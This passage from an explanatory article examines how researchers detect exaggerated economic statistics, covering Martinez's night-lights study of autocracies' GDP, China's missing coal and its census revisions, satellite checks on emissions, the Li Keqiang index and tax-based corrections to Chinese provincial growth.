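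The pattern could again have an honest explanation, because a dictatorship may respond to good times by building dams and roads, which add a lot to investment and little to the light. Martinez therefore let the elasticity vary with each component's share of GDP. The gradient hardly changed, though fewer countries had the necessary data. The implied overstatement was 21 percent, and the gradient's p-value was 0.079, meaning that if there were no true gradient, one at least this far from zero would turn up by chance about 8 percent of the time.

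The gradient seemed to depend on political institutions in the expected way. It was smaller in countries with an elected legislature, an elected executive or a constitutional court, and in those where the central bank controlled monetary policy. It was larger in civilian dictatorships than in military or royal ones, and larger in countries that had been communist.

Outside supervision may also restrain exaggeration. The International Monetary Fund's Special Data Dissemination Standard sets rules on the quality and availability of statistics for countries that want to borrow on international markets. In the 2018 draft, Martinez found no gradient among the countries that had signed up. But joining is voluntary, so governments with honest figures may simply be more willing to sign.

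### Could something other than lying explain it?

Dictatorships might depend more on industries that give off little light. To test this, Martinez let the elasticity vary with the shares of agriculture, industry, manufacturing and services in GDP, and with income from oil and other natural resources. The elasticity was lower where agriculture was more important, as expected, but the autocracy gradient stayed the same. Differences in these broad shares therefore don't explain the gradient, but differences within a sector still could, because a cement works and an electronics plant both count as manufacturing. The sector shares also come from the governments whose figures are in doubt, and if officials inflate investment, they probably also distort the figures for the sectors that supply it.

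Electrification raises light more than it raises GDP, and governments of different kinds may extend the grid at different speeds. Martinez allowed for the share of people with access to electricity, in towns and in the countryside, and the gradient again remained. Access is a rough measure, however, because it counts a house with a single bulb the same as a well-lit one and leaves out street lighting, which the government controls. The direction of the error is also uncertain. If a dictatorship added lighting faster than its economy grew, its elasticity would be lower, which would hide some of its exaggeration.

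A third possibility is that growth under dictators happens mostly in the capital, where DMSP readings may already be at their ceiling. Dictators may also discourage people from moving to cities. Martinez controlled for the urban share of the population, the numbers of saturated and unlit cells, and how unevenly light is spread over the country, and none of these changed the result much. These checks are convincing, especially since Chiovelli and colleagues later found that correcting for the brightness ceiling and blurring made little difference to national elasticities.

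Other faults of DMSP are also unlikely to be the cause. The year effects remove most of the distortion from changes of satellite. Martinez also let the elasticity vary by year, by the latitude and longitude of the capital, and across 17 world regions. The regional test matters most, because Africa has many autocracies and its GDP responds to light very differently from the world average.

Weak statistical offices are a more serious alternative explanation, since many dictatorships are poor countries. Martinez points out that guesswork should produce errors in both directions, not a steady bias toward high growth. He also used World Bank information on the statistical practices of 117 developing countries, such as how recently they had held a census or updated their price indexes. Controlling for each practice left the gradient about the same, but it was already weaker in this smaller group,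 with an implied overstatement of 18 percent and a p-value of 0.073. And some honest methods do consistently overstate growth, such as those that underestimate inflation. The larger gradient in formerly communist countries could reflect inherited accounting methods as well as old habits of lying.

Statistical noise could also produce a gradient without any dishonesty. Noise in the lights flattens the fitted line, but less where true growth varies more (see the formula for ψ). With Henderson's figures for growth over 13 years (β = 1.15, σ_y² = 0.054 and σ_x² = 0.128), the elasticity is 0.311. If σ_y² were 0.0905 in dictatorships, their elasticity would be 0.420, which is 35 percent higher, even if every official figure were correct. The standard deviation of true growth would have to be only about 30 percent larger in dictatorships than elsewhere, which is plausible because many of them depend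 on oil or are recovering from war.

The test of GDP components is the best answer to this objection. Noise in the lights would flatten the line for every component, so a difference in noise should create a gradient in all of them. Martinez found a gradient in investment and government spending but none in consumption or trade. The separate estimates are not precise enough to exclude small gradients in consumption and trade, but noise alone is unlikely to explain the contrast.

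He also tracked countries whose status changed. When a country became "not free" and stayed so for at least six years, its elasticity rose, and after five years it was clearly above that of free countries. When a country left the category, its elasticity fell, and within about three years it was statistically indistinguishable from that of free countries. Permanent features such as climate or geography cannot explain these changes. But a coup or a democratic opening also changes much else in an economy, including who invests and in what.

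Together, these tests make it likely that autocracies exaggerate their growth. The size of the exaggeration is less certain, because Martinez's 2018 results ranged from 7 to about 40 percent depending on how he defined autocracy and which comparison he made.

### Criticism and attempts to repeat the result

Chan and colleagues object to the assumption that lights and GDP are related in the same way everywhere. Latitude, electrification and customs of lighting differ, and a researcher who ignores this will find manipulation too often. They studied 132 countries from 1992 to 2008 and gave each its own elasticity:

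growth in GDP = γᵢ × growth in lights + λ × X + year effect + error

Here γᵢ is the elasticity of country i, and X is a feature of its politics, such as the popularity of the government. If the figures are reported honestly, λ should be zero. Their criticism applies most directly to Magee and Doces, who used one elasticity for all countries. Martinez's main equation lets the elasticity vary only with the autocracy score. When he gave every country its own elasticity, the jump for the least free countries shrank by almost half, to the 22 percent in the table, with a p-value of 0.085. This stricter test loses much of the evidence because it uses only countries whose scores changed. Still, the smaller jump suggests that fixed differences between countries account for part of the headline figure.

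Chan and colleagues also cast doubt on the honesty of democracies. In their data, when a government overstated growth by 1 percent, the share of people who intended to vote for it later rose by about 0.5 percent. They found this only in democracies, and found no sign that unpopular governments were more likely to exaggerate. They conclude that exaggerating growth wins governments support. But the result could also come from real growth that the satellites missed, since voters may reward a government when incomes rise in offices or on farms without adding light. If Chan and colleagues are right about manipulation, Martinez's baseline of free countries is inflated, and his 35 percent measures only how much more autocracies exaggerate than democracies do.

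An automated check titled *Martinez (2022)* translated Martinez's code from the statistics program Stata into Python and obtained a gradient of 0.0216, against 0.022 in the article. This confirms that one coefficient follows from the published data, but it doesn't show whether the gradient comes from lying.

Other researchers have begun to use such corrections in their own work. Alvarez, Geloso and Scheck (2024), in *Revisiting the relationship between economic freedom and development*, adjusted autocracies' figures for exaggeration before comparing economic freedom with prosperity. They explained in *Nighttime light intensity exposes failure of autocratic regimes*, published by the Fraser Institute, a think tank that campaigns for free markets, that the adjustment made the association between economic freedom and income 10 to 62 percent stronger. One more point of economic freedom, on a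 ten-point scale, was associated with 5 to 24 percent more growth than earlier estimates had implied. These results rest on the assumption that autocracies exaggerate, so they are not further evidence of exaggeration.

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the study with VIIRS data or a formal rebuttal of it. A repeat would be worthwhile because the original data end in 2013 and cannot show how governments have reported growth since then. Chiovelli and colleagues' combined DMSP and VIIRS series, which runs to 2023, could supply the lights data. A sharper sensor would not settle the dispute over how to interpret the results. *Aggregation Bias in Proxy Measurement*, which uses VIIRS data for 2012 to 2019, concludes that lights can predict the level of local output in some countries, provided that researchers first use reliable local figures to set the conversion from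 light to output. This is hard to do for a dictatorship, because its output figures are the ones in doubt.

### Why an average cannot convict one country

The 35 percent is an average, and very different patterns of reporting could produce it. If two-thirds of autocracies reported honestly and the other third reported twice their true growth, the average overstatement would be 33 percent. The average would not show which governments had exaggerated.

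Martinez's rankings of countries need the same caution. He told the Harris School of Public Policy that five of the 20 fastest-growing economies between 1992 and 2013 were democracies by official figures, and ten were after his adjustment. In the 2018 draft, whose data ended earlier, the adjustment raised the number of "free" countries in the top 20 from four to nine. Estonia, Latvia and South Korea were among the countries that entered, and Ethiopia, Laos and Sudan were among those that dropped out. The size of each adjustment depends only on a country's reported growth and its Freedom House score. Ethiopia therefore loses its place because of how autocracies behave on average, and an autocracy that reported the same growth honestly and had the same score would be marked down just as much.

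The adjustment treats China and Myanmar alike because Freedom House rates them the same, but their night lights give different evidence. Both countries reported growth of slightly more than 1.2 log points between 1992–93 and 2005–06. The draft's long-run value of s is 0.068, so for a country at the end of the scale, the adjustment divides reported growth by 1 + 6 × 0.068 = 1.41. This leaves a little under 0.9 log points for each country, a deduction of about 0.35. After allowing for the flatness of the fitted line, however, the lights left an unexplained gap of about 0.35 for Myanmar and only 0.19 for China.

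A footnote in the draft gives the adjustment's effect as a fall in annual growth from 6.3 to 4.9 percent, but those figures result from treating log points as ordinary percentages. The correct conversion gives a fall from 9.8 to 6.9 percent a year.

Growth in a single year is harder still to check. Suppose a dictatorship's economy grew by 4 percent and the government reported 5.4, an overstatement of 1.4 percentage points. DMSP readings for Sicily moved by about 6 percent a year when almost nothing on the ground had changed, and with an elasticity of 0.277, an error that large shifts predicted growth by 1.7 points. A large country's total is steadier than Sicily's, and comparison with other countries in the same year removes some of the noise. But GDP and light also diverge for real reasons, such as a good harvest or new streetlights. Lights therefore can't establish a 1.4-point overstatement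 in one year, though the same exaggeration repeated across dozens of countries and two decades can show up clearly in the average.

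## China's missing coal, 1997 to 2015

Energy use should reveal a false growth figure more directly than night lights can, because factories and homes cannot run without energy. Official statistics showed China's real GDP rising by 24.7 percent from 1997 to 2000 while its energy consumption fell by 12.8 percent. Rawski (2001), in *What is happening to China's GDP statistics?*, concluded that the growth figures were greatly exaggerated. But over the next 14 years the National Bureau of Statistics raised its energy figures several times, nearly always by adding coal, and the revised figures no longer showed a fall in energy use.

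### Growth without energy

Rawski, an economist at the University of Pittsburgh, argued from energy intensity, the amount of energy used per unit of GDP. The official figures implied that it had changed by this factor in three years:

(1 − 0.128) / (1 + 0.247) = 0.70

A fall of 30 percent seemed implausible to him, even though computer making and other industries that need little energy were growing fast. China's power stations, coke ovens and oil refineries had become less efficient at converting energy in 1998. He also compared the period with earlier booms in Asia:

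| Economy and period | Real GDP (% change) | Energy use (% change) | Implied energy intensity (% change) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1957–61 | 52.8 | 40.1 | −8 |
| Taiwan, 1967–71 | 49.7 | 85.2 | +24 |
| South Korea, 1977–81 | 21.6 | 33.6 | +10 |
| China, 1987–91 | 31.8 | 19.8 | −9 |
| China, 1997–2001 | 34.5 | −11.8 | −34 |

In the four earlier booms, energy use, employment and consumer prices all rose along with output. After 1997, China's energy use and prices both fell. But the comparison is rough. Rawski's article gives the post-1997 change in energy use as −5.5 percent, but its annual figures compound to −11.8 percent, and the 2001 figure measures energy production, not consumption. Taiwan's figure appears to be for electricity, which usually grows faster than total energy use.

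Rawski found other oddities in the figures for 1998. Farm output rose in all but one province, although the year's floods were among China's ten worst natural disasters of the century. Industrial production rose 10.75 percent, but physical output fell for 53 of 94 major products. Investment rose 13.9 percent, while steel consumption and cement output each rose by less than 5 percent.

Rawski based his own estimate of growth on airline traffic. Air travelers were well off, their incomes were probably rising faster than average, and a price war had cut domestic fares by 30 to 40 percent. Yet passenger traffic on domestic routes grew only 2.2 percent in 1998, so Rawski took that figure as a generous upper limit for GDP growth, compared with the official 7.8 percent. This is a weak argument, because companies and government offices also buy tickets, and they can cut travel while output grows.

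Rawski estimated growth of between −2 and 2 percent in 1998, between −2.5 and 2 percent in 1999, and somewhat higher after that. His estimates imply total growth of between 0.4 and 11.4 percent from 1997 to 2001, at most a third of the official 34.5 percent. He described these numbers as little more than guesses. An official at the statistics bureau had already asked him why he thought he could measure China's GDP if the bureau could not.

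### Other explanations

Rawski suspected that the national bureau had given in to the same political pressure as local officials. The bureau had begun rejecting the provinces' growth reports in 1998, but it never publicly explained how it calculated its own national figure. Movshuk (2002) examined a second source of exaggeration alongside political pressure, an outdated method that persistently underestimated inflation.

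Holz (2003) placed Rawski's doubts within the wider difficulty of compiling statistics while a planned economy becomes a market one. He cited the economist Albert Keidel, who found that growth calculated from production was sometimes higher and sometimes lower than growth calculated from spending. This suggests poor measurement more than a steady effort to exaggerate, though both calculations could still be too high.

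The fall in energy use might also have been real. Sinton and Fridley (2000), in *Trends in China's Energy Consumption*, listed many possible reasons, including a shift from heavy industry to services, higher electricity prices, and urban families switching from coal stoves to central heating and gas. Owyang and Shell note that such changes make energy an imperfect guide to output.

Electricity use was a problem for Rawski's argument. *Accuracy and Reliability of China's Energy Statistics* (Sinton, 2001) pointed out that it kept rising in step with reported industrial output, and factories that had nearly stopped growing would have needed little more electricity. Electricity is metered, which is one reason later growth indexes rely on it, but the fall in energy use was almost entirely in coal, which nobody metered. A later commentary, Rhodium Group's *China's GDP* (2019), wrongly describes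 Rawski's evidence as a sharp drop in electricity output.

### Coal from closed mines

China's system for collecting energy statistics dated from the planned economy and relied on every producer reporting fully. Mines run by townships and villages produced 18 percent of the country's coal in 1980 and 49 percent in 1995, according to China Brief's *China's Botched Coal Statistics*. Sinton, a researcher at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, described two coal markets. Large state mines sold to large state customers, and the statistics bureau could count both sellers and buyers. Tens of thousands of small mines sold to nearby households and small factories, and the bureau did not regularly survey either group. Fewer than six of its staff compiled the national energy statistics.

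In 1998 the government began closing small coal mines. It told the United Nations that these mines had pushed supply far above demand (UNECE, *Restructuring of the Coal Industry in China*, 2001). It reported that 46,000 of the 74,000 mines operating in 1997 had shut by the end of 2000. Even the state-run *China Coal News* reported that many of them soon reopened, but official production figures left out their output.

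China's coal accounts stopped balancing. In the table below, the 1997 figures come from the National Bureau of Statistics' *Coal Balance Sheet*. The 2000 figures come from the bureau's later *Coal Balance Sheet*, except for consumption, which comes from its *Consumption of Total Energy and Its Main Varieties by Sector (2000)*.

| Million tons of coal | 1997 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1,373 | 998 |
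| Imports minus exports | −29 | −53 |
| Taken from stocks (minus: added) | −13 | 37 |
| Available for use | 1,332 | 982 |
| Reported consumption | 1,392 | 1,245 |
| Consumption without a known source | 61 | 264 |

The unexplained part grew from 4 to 21 percent of consumption. The bureau was evidently counting a larger share of the coal burned than of the coal mined, even though producers are usually easier to count than consumers because there are fewer of them.

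Sinton's figures, which were preliminary for 2000, showed a gap of 370 million tons for 1999 and 2000 together. To test whether closed mines could explain it, he assumed that half of the 46,000 had reopened and that each produced 8,000 tons a year, which was typical for a small mine. Together they would have produced about 183 million tons a year, which over two years is roughly the size of the gap. He called the calculation hypothetical, but Chinese estimates were similar. Liu Xueyi and Liu Anhua of the China Energy Research Association put unreported output at 52 million tons in 1998, 225 million in 1999, 260 million in 2000 and about 175 million in each of the next two years.

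Accounts differ on who was responsible. China Brief, a newsletter of the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, blames local governments, which wanted the mines' tax revenue and underreported coal to appear to comply with Beijing's production cap. Wang and Chandler (2011), in *Understanding Energy Intensity Data in China*, give a more innocent explanation, that local statistics bureaus assumed the mines had closed as ordered and nobody checked. Both probably happened in different places, and the national figures would look the same either way. Wang and Chandler add that uncounted mines explain the fall in reported output but not the fall in reported consumption.

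### Rawski's comparison with revised figures

Rawski was using early figures, which China's National Bureau of Statistics was already revising. The table below shows how the energy total changed in later editions, in millions of tons of coal equivalent (one ton is 29.3 gigajoules of energy from any source). The second row comes from the 2001 edition of the bureau's *Total Consumption of Energy and Its Composition*, and the third from the 2004 edition.

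| Source of the energy figures | 1997 | 2000 | Change | Implied change in energy intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rawski's article | | | −12.8% | −30% |
| Yearbook table of 2001 | 1,378 | 1,280 | −7.1% | −26% |
| Yearbook table of 2004 | 1,378 | 1,303 | −5.4% | −24% |
| After two economic censuses | under 1,378 | about 1,458 | at least +5.8% | −15% or less |

The biggest change came from the economic censuses, in which officials try to visit every business instead of mailing forms to the larger ones. According to Wang and Chandler, the first two censuses together raised the energy figure for 2000 by 11.9 percent, and the second also lowered the figure for 1997. Their series uses a slightly different accounting method from the yearbook tables, so the last row applies only their percentage (1,303 × 1.119 = 1,458). Because the 1997 figure was lowered, the true increase on this basis is more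 than 5.8 percent.

The contradiction that Rawski started from therefore disappears. Energy use rose, and energy intensity fell at most half as much as he had calculated. The censuses showed that reported consumption was also too low, although Sinton had thought it might already include the coal from closed mines.

The revised figures do not prove that official growth was right. In the boom of 1987 to 1991, China's energy use rose 0.62 percent for each 1 percent of GDP growth. At that ratio, a 5.8 percent rise in energy use from 1997 to 2000 would correspond to GDP growth of about 9 percent. This is slightly above 7 percent, the top of Rawski's range for those three years, and far below the official 24.7 percent. But the ratio was 0.76 in Japan's boom and more than 1.5 in South Korea's, so it varies too much to give a growth rate. The censuses did not lower GDP. The second raised the figure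 for 2008 by 4.3 percent, mainly by finding service businesses that ordinary surveys had missed.

The revised energy figures are also partly guesswork. Korsbakken, Peters and Andrew explain in *Uncertainties around reductions in China's coal use and CO2 emissions* that a census collects data for only one year, and the bureau extrapolates to correct earlier years. The second census raised the energy figures for every year from 1999 to 2006 by the same 5.3 percent, which suggests that the bureau applied a scaling rule rather than counting coal. Nobody went back to measure how much coal China burned in 1999, so only evidence from outside the bureau can show that the original figures were too low.

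### A satellite check on coal

Burning fuel at high temperatures produces nitrogen oxides, including nitrogen dioxide, which absorbs light at particular wavelengths. A satellite instrument can therefore estimate how much nitrogen dioxide lies between the ground and the upper air. *Verification of energy consumption in China during 1996–2003* (Akimoto, Ohara and colleagues, 2006) tested three sets of Chinese energy statistics against readings from GOME, a European satellite instrument. These were the national and provincial figures in the bureau's energy yearbook and the energy balances of the International Energy Agency, which depend on what governments report.

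The researchers used each data set to calculate how much nitrogen oxide China should have emitted. They then compared the growth in these emissions with the growth in nitrogen dioxide over the North China Plain, which they took from the average of two published analyses of satellite data.

| Measure | Growth, 1996 to 2002 |
|---|---|
| Nitrogen dioxide seen by satellite | about 50% |
| Emissions implied by provincial figures | 25% |
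| Emissions implied by International Energy Agency figures | 15% |
| Emissions implied by national totals | less than 15% |

Akimoto and colleagues concluded that the national and International Energy Agency figures understated the growth by more than the uncertainty in the satellite readings could explain, and advised against using either for emissions estimates. The provincial figures might be consistent with the readings, though the team suspected that they also missed some fuel after 1999. The uncertainty was evidently wide, since it could explain a shortfall of 25 percentage points but not one of 35.

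The instrument seems to have been steady enough for this test. Irie et al. (2005), in *Evaluation of long-term tropospheric NO2 data obtained by GOME over East Asia*, compared its readings with other measurements and found that any drift was much smaller than the rise over China's industrial areas. The estimate of how much nitrogen oxide the fuel produced is less certain. Cars produce nitrogen oxides too, and a ton of coal gives off more of them in a power station than in a household stove. If the researchers underestimated how fast traffic or power generation was growing, nitrogen dioxide could have risen faster than they predicted even if the coal figures were right.

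The period also includes 2001 and 2002, when reported coal use was already recovering, so the test cannot show what happened in 1998 or 1999 alone. Still, errors in a European satellite's readings do not depend on whether a county official counted a closed mine, so the satellite is a more independent check than comparing two series from the same bureau. Its readings suggest that the energy statistics were wrong, regardless of any errors in GDP. Later researchers have used satellites to monitor individual power stations.

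### The provinces' extra coal

The provincial energy figures had come closest to the satellite measurements, although the provinces were known for exaggerating their GDP. By 2010 the provincial and national figures were much further apart. In *The gigatonne gap in China's carbon dioxide inventories*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2012) used the same method to calculate China's 2010 carbon dioxide emissions from each set of figures. They got 7,693 million tons from the national figures and 9,084 million from the provincial ones. The difference of 1.4 billion tons was larger than the annual emissions of Japan, then the world's fourth-largest emitter.

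Coal accounted for 71 percent of the gap. The provinces together reported using 3,910 million tons of raw coal, 24 percent more than the 3,163 million in the national accounts. Most of the discrepancy was in manufacturing and in coal washing, which removes rock and dirt before sale. The bureau said the discrepancy arose because it and the provinces used different factors to convert fuels into a common unit of energy. Guan and colleagues pointed out that different factors would not change the number of tons.

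They suggested two causes. Small firms, which produced 31 percent of China's coal in 2009, often had no energy records and no staff to keep them. Political incentives also made the two sets of figures differ. Provincial officials who had inflated their GDP might report more energy use to match it, while national officials had a reason to report less because the government had promised to cut energy intensity by 20 percent between 2005 and 2010.

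The evidence that provinces exaggerated their figures is mixed. In 2010 their GDP figures added up to about 9 percent more than the national figure, and their raw coal output to 8 percent more, but the excess for steel, pig iron and cement was only 2 to 3 percent. Provinces could have raised their coal use figures to match exaggerated GDP, but that would explain only part of the 24 percent excess in coal use.

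### The revision of 2015

In 2015 the bureau published new energy figures based on its third economic census, which covered 2013. They raised the 2013 figure for energy from coal by 13.6 percent, to 2.81 billion tons of coal equivalent. Adjustments to oil and gas were much smaller. The table shows the three rounds of revision by year, in percent. The first two columns are for all energy and come from Wang and Chandler. The last is for coal alone. Its figures for 2000 to 2004 come from *Recent statistical revisions suggest higher historical coal consumption in China* (2015), a note by the US government's energy statistics agency, the EIA, and the rest come from Korsbakken and colleagues.

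| Year | First census, all energy | Second census, all energy | Third census, coal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 2.9 | 5.3 | |
| 2000 | 6.3 | 5.3 | up to 14 |
| 2001 | 5.7 | 5.3 | up to 14 |
| 2002 | 2.5 | 5.3 | up to 14 |
| 2003 | 2.5 | 5.3 | up to 14 |
| 2004 | | 5.3 | up to 14 |
| 2005 | | 5.3 | 12–14 |
| 2006 | | 5.3 | 12–14 |
| 2007 | | 5.9 | 12–14 |
| 2008–2012 | | | 12–14 |
| 2013 | | | 13.6 |

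The coal added to the statistics for 2000 to 2013 came to 2.86 billion tons of coal equivalent, more than China used in all of 2013. Korsbakken and his colleagues at a climate research center in Oslo calculated that the addition raised China's estimated carbon dioxide emissions for those years by 7.6 billion tons.

The bureau gave no official explanation, but Korsbakken and colleagues point to its methods. Between censuses, the bureau collects reports from large businesses and only samples the small ones, so it can miss more and more coal as small firms multiply. Wang and Chandler had found signs of this in Shaanxi province. The official capacity of its township and village mines fell from 44 to 27 million tons between 2007 and 2008, while their reported output rose from 59 to 83 million tons, about three times their official capacity.

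The third census brought several series into line. Before it, China's coal production, adjusted for trade and stocks, exceeded reported consumption in 2012 by 274 million tons, whereas in 2000 consumption had been larger. For 2013 the difference was only 0.1 percent. The gap between the provincial and national figures, which was 24 percent in 2012, also nearly closed. Raising the national figure by about 14 percent would have closed only a little over half of that gap, so the provincial total for 2013 must have come down as well. The bureau's revisions therefore imply that the national figure had been too low and the provincial one probably too high. The agreement did not last, and *Assessment to China's Recent Emission Pattern Shifts* (2021) found considerable inconsistencies between the provincial and national figures even after a fourth census.

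Dialogue Earth's *China's coal conundrum* argues that the bureau was not hiding coal from the rest of the world, because the 2015 revision also raised the figures for renewable energy, which a government worried about its image would have had no reason to understate. The trouble that the earlier errors caused inside China is better evidence. According to China Brief, the environmental agency used the coal statistics to estimate sulfur dioxide emissions, and an unexpected fall in the coal figures damaged the credibility of its plans to control acid rain. Chinese energy modelers had to contradict the official figures or build the errors into their forecasts, and most such work stopped after the late 1990s. A government that was deceiving only foreigners would have given its own planners better numbers. Some local officials did have reasons to hide coal, but they were hiding it from the central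 government.

Foreign organizations still repeated the errors. The International Energy Agency estimated that world emissions fell slightly in 2014, based on a preliminary Chinese report that coal consumption had fallen 2.9 percent. That report counted tons of coal, and later figures showed that the energy China got from coal had not fallen. Korsbakken and colleagues estimate that China's emissions rose by about 0.8 percent that year.

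The revisions changed growth rates less than levels. From 2001 to 2013, the average revision to a year's growth in coal use was only 0.38 percentage points. If a bureau misses the same share of coal every year, its growth rates will be right no matter how large that share is, so a steady series isn't evidence that the total is complete.

The censuses changed the electricity figures less than the coal figures. The first two left the totals for hydropower and nuclear power unchanged, and Wang and Chandler have high confidence in those totals. In Wang and Chandler's breakdown for 2007, the second census also left total electricity consumption unchanged, but it reassigned 5.4 million tons of coal equivalent from industry and farming to households (the entry for farming is printed as −123 but has to be −1.23 for the column to add up). If the table counts electricity at its heat content, that is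 about 44 terawatt-hours a year, equal to a constant demand of 5 gigawatts.

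## Liaoning and the Li Keqiang index

In 2007 Li Keqiang, then Communist Party secretary of the northeastern province of Liaoning and later China's premier, told an American diplomat that GDP figures were "man-made" and therefore unreliable. To judge Liaoning's economy, he looked instead at electricity consumption, rail freight and bank loans. Electricity consumption had risen 10 percent the year before. He thought the freight figure fairly accurate because the railway charges by weight, and the loan figure because banks charge interest. He said with a smile that all other figures, especially GDP, were "for reference only". *Juking the Stats?* (Wallace 2014) quotes the American cable about the conversation, which is dated 15 March 2007 and was later published by WikiLeaks.

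### What Liaoning admitted

According to *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source*, Liaoning's governor publicly admitted in 2017 that the province's local governments had falsified fiscal data from 2011 to 2014 and that other economic statistics were also inaccurate. Koty's *Why People Don't Trust China's Official Statistics* cites state press reports that cities and counties had exaggerated their revenue by at least 20 percent, and one county by 127 percent in 2013. The admission covers later years than Li's remark, so it does not show that he was right about the GDP figures at the time.

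Liaoning's statistical bureau then published a GDP figure about 22 percent below the previous year's. Inner Mongolia's published figure fell about 11 percent a year later. *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) calculates both drops, which include any real change in output during the year. The authorities had arrested leaders in both provinces for corruption and accused them, among other things, of overstating GDP.

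Until 2020, provinces calculated their own GDP separately from the national figure. Local statistics bureaus were formally branches of the national bureau, but local governments funded them and promoted their staff. Some residents used government message boards to comment on doubtful data, and the share of such comments rose after the first city in Liaoning began publishing on the social network WeChat in 2013. Across 292 Chinese cities, the social media study found that joining WeChat was associated with 0.49 percentage points less exaggeration on average, but with more exaggeration where residents seldom complained or sued.

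### Growth in years when leaders change

Wallace looked for exaggeration at the moments when officials have most to gain from it. If officials inflate GDP to win promotion but leave the less noticed electricity figures alone, reported GDP should pull ahead of electricity when a province's top posts change hands. For each province and year, Wallace calculated:

gap = reported GDP growth − growth in electricity consumption

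In 30 provinces from 2000 to 2009, the gap (GDP growth minus growth in electricity use) was 0.9 to 1.0 percentage points higher in years when the party secretary or governor changed, after allowing for industrial growth, income per person and lasting differences between provinces. The standard error was about 0.5, so the annual result is only borderline statistically significant. Quarterly data for 2001 to 2008 gave a somewhat larger effect of 1.2 to 1.6 points. Electricity use was growing faster than GDP, so the average gap was negative, at −0.5 points in years with a change of leader and −2.9 in the years that followed. A new leader may prefer a low starting point that makes later growth look better.

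A departing leader might also have stimulated the real economy in ways that used little electricity. Wallace controlled for the size of the service sector and for growth in construction, and the effect remained. But the energy-intensity target for 2005 to 2010 may have given an official hoping for promotion a reason to close energy-hungry factories or underreport their consumption. Either would lower the electricity figure and widen its gap with GDP, and the test cannot distinguish this from inflated GDP.

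National figures for electricity and GDP diverge more sharply. At the beginning of 2009, after the financial crisis, electricity production was about 10 percent lower than a year earlier, but official GDP growth had slowed only to 6.8 percent. Wallace finds this suspicious but thinks one episode is not enough to establish fraud. Steel and aluminum plants use far more electricity per unit of output than shops and offices do, so a slump that hits them hardest reduces electricity use more than GDP.

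Good Authority's *Why it matters that China is admitting that its statistics are unreliable* describes a working paper in which many provinces reported growth just above their growth target and very few reported growth below it. Honest figures should not bunch like this unless provinces can steer their economies very precisely or set targets they are sure to meet.

### Taxes as a check on GDP

Chen and colleagues asked whether the national bureau discounts the provinces' GDP figures enough. After 2003, the entire difference between provincial and national GDP was in industry. When GDP is measured by spending, the difference was in investment, where the provinces' total exceeded the national figure by about 13 percent of GDP in 2016. Martinez also found exaggerated investment figures across autocracies. Nobody audits the project reports behind China's investment figures. Provincial bureaus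 then balance their accounts by adjusting net exports, for which they have no data. Liaoning's net exports went from −104 billion yuan in 2014 to 304 billion in 2015, when the province cut its investment figure but not yet its GDP.

For an outside measurement, the economists used value-added tax, which firms pay on the difference between their sales and their purchases from other firms. Revenue should therefore rise in step with value added, and a local government that overstates it loses real money. The two series agreed fairly well until 2007 or 2008. After 2009 the tax revenue from industry grew about 3.4 percentage points a year more slowly than official industrial GDP. Industry was about a third of the economy, so this lowers GDP growth by roughly 3.4 × 1/3 = 1.1 points. Further corrections lower it more:

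| GDP growth before removing inflation, average for 2010–16 | % a year |
|---|---|
| Official | 11.50 |
| After correcting industry | 10.37 |
| After also correcting wholesale and retail trade | 9.96 |
| After also correcting construction | 9.65 |

The last line gives the paper's best-known result, that growth was about 1.8 points lower than reported. The abstract of Chen and colleagues' earlier version gave 1.7 points for 2008 to 2016, and people still cite both numbers. The economists inferred the construction correction instead of taking it from tax data. They accepted the official figures for consumption and trade, so lower GDP had to mean lower investment, much of which is construction. The paper also puts growth since 2013 at about half the official rate, but its own table gives about 83 percent.

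A second method gave a smaller correction. Chen and colleagues estimated how provincial GDP had moved with night lights, tax revenue, electricity, rail freight and foreign trade before 2008, and used that relationship to predict later growth. The version that runs to 2016, which leaves out lights and national taxes, gives average growth of 10.88 percent, 0.6 percentage points below the official rate. Its estimate for 2010 is higher than the official figure. The two methods still tend to pick out the same provinces.

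The tax method assumes that revenue stays proportional to output, so a tax cut or weaker collection would look like exaggerated GDP. Liaoning's officials also admitted falsifying fiscal revenue itself. Chen and colleagues took value-added tax from the national tax administration, so the false entries may have been in other taxes and fees. They estimated that Liaoning's 2015 GDP was 9 percent too high, much less than the 22 percent drop, perhaps partly because they started from the official 2009 level and so missed any earlier exaggeration. For Inner Mongolia they estimated 15 percent, more than the 11 percent drop. The method seems able to identify provinces that exaggerate GDP, but not to measure accurately by how much.

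### How the index works

The cable lists Li's three indicators without a formula. *The Economist* combined them in an index named after him, which in its usual form is a simple average:

Li Keqiang index = (growth in electricity + growth in rail freight + growth in bank loans) / 3

In the first three quarters of 2026, China used 3.9 percent more electricity than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Power use surges in China's EV charging, data service sectors* (2026). Suppose that rail freight grew by 2 percent and loans by 6 percent, which are round numbers for illustration and not official figures. Then:

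index = (3.9 + 2 + 6) / 3 = 4.0 percent

A Bloomberg version weights electricity and loans at 40 percent each and freight at 20 percent, which raises the result to 4.4 percent. Neither result is an estimate of GDP growth. An economy can grow by 5 percent while its freight grows by 1 percent, so an analyst has to work out how the index normally moves with output.

The choice of weights matters because the three series often diverge. In 2015 freight fell sharply and electricity growth was weak, while lending kept growing fast. A reader who relied on freight would have concluded that China was close to recession, while one who relied on loans would have seen little change.

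### Night lights as referee

Clark and colleagues used night lights to choose the weights, not to measure China's growth directly. National light totals jump when a new satellite takes over, as in 2010, and from year to year they are not correlated with official GDP growth. The economists instead compared provinces within the same year to see which indicators grew fastest where lights grew fastest.

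Let y be true output. Then:

lights = f(y) + ε_L

indicator k = α_k + β_k × y + ε_k

If errors in the lights are unrelated to errors in the indicators, each indicator moves with the lights only because both move with true output:

cov(indicator k, lights) = β_k × cov(y, f(y))

cov(indicator k, y) = β_k × var(y)

Each indicator's covariance with lights is its covariance with true output multiplied by the same number, c = cov(y, f(y)) / var(y). Regression coefficients depend only on these covariances and on how the indicators move with one another, so regressing lights on the indicators gives c times the coefficients from regressing true output on them. Dividing each coefficient by the sum of the coefficients removes c and leaves the best weights for predicting true output. Noise in the lights makes the weights less precise but does not bias them toward any indicator.

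The data covered 2004 to 2013 and 27 areas, after the economists had merged Beijing, Tianjin, Shanghai and Chongqing with neighboring provinces. One percent more electricity went with 0.153 percent more light, one percent more freight with 0.035 percent, and one percent more lending with 0.275 percent. These add up to 0.463, so the weights are:

electricity: 0.153 / 0.463 = 33 percent

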